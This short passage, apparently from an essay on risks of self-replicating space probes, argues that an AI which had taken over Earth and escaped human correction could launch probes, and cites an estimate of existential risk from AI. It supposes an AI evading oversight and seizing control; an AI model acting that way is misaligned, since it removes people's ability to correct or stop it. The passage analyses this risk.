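There are fewer separate obstacles if an AI launches the probes. An AI that had taken over the Earth would already have got past human correction, and it could probably do the engineering if physics allows it. The risk of it launching probes therefore depends mostly on how likely such a takeover is and how many of the AI's possible goals would make use of distant matter. Häggström put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at around 10%, though many experts would give a much higher or lower figure.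 A launch treaty would not bind an AI that had escaped human direction, so people would have to act before it escaped to stop its probes.
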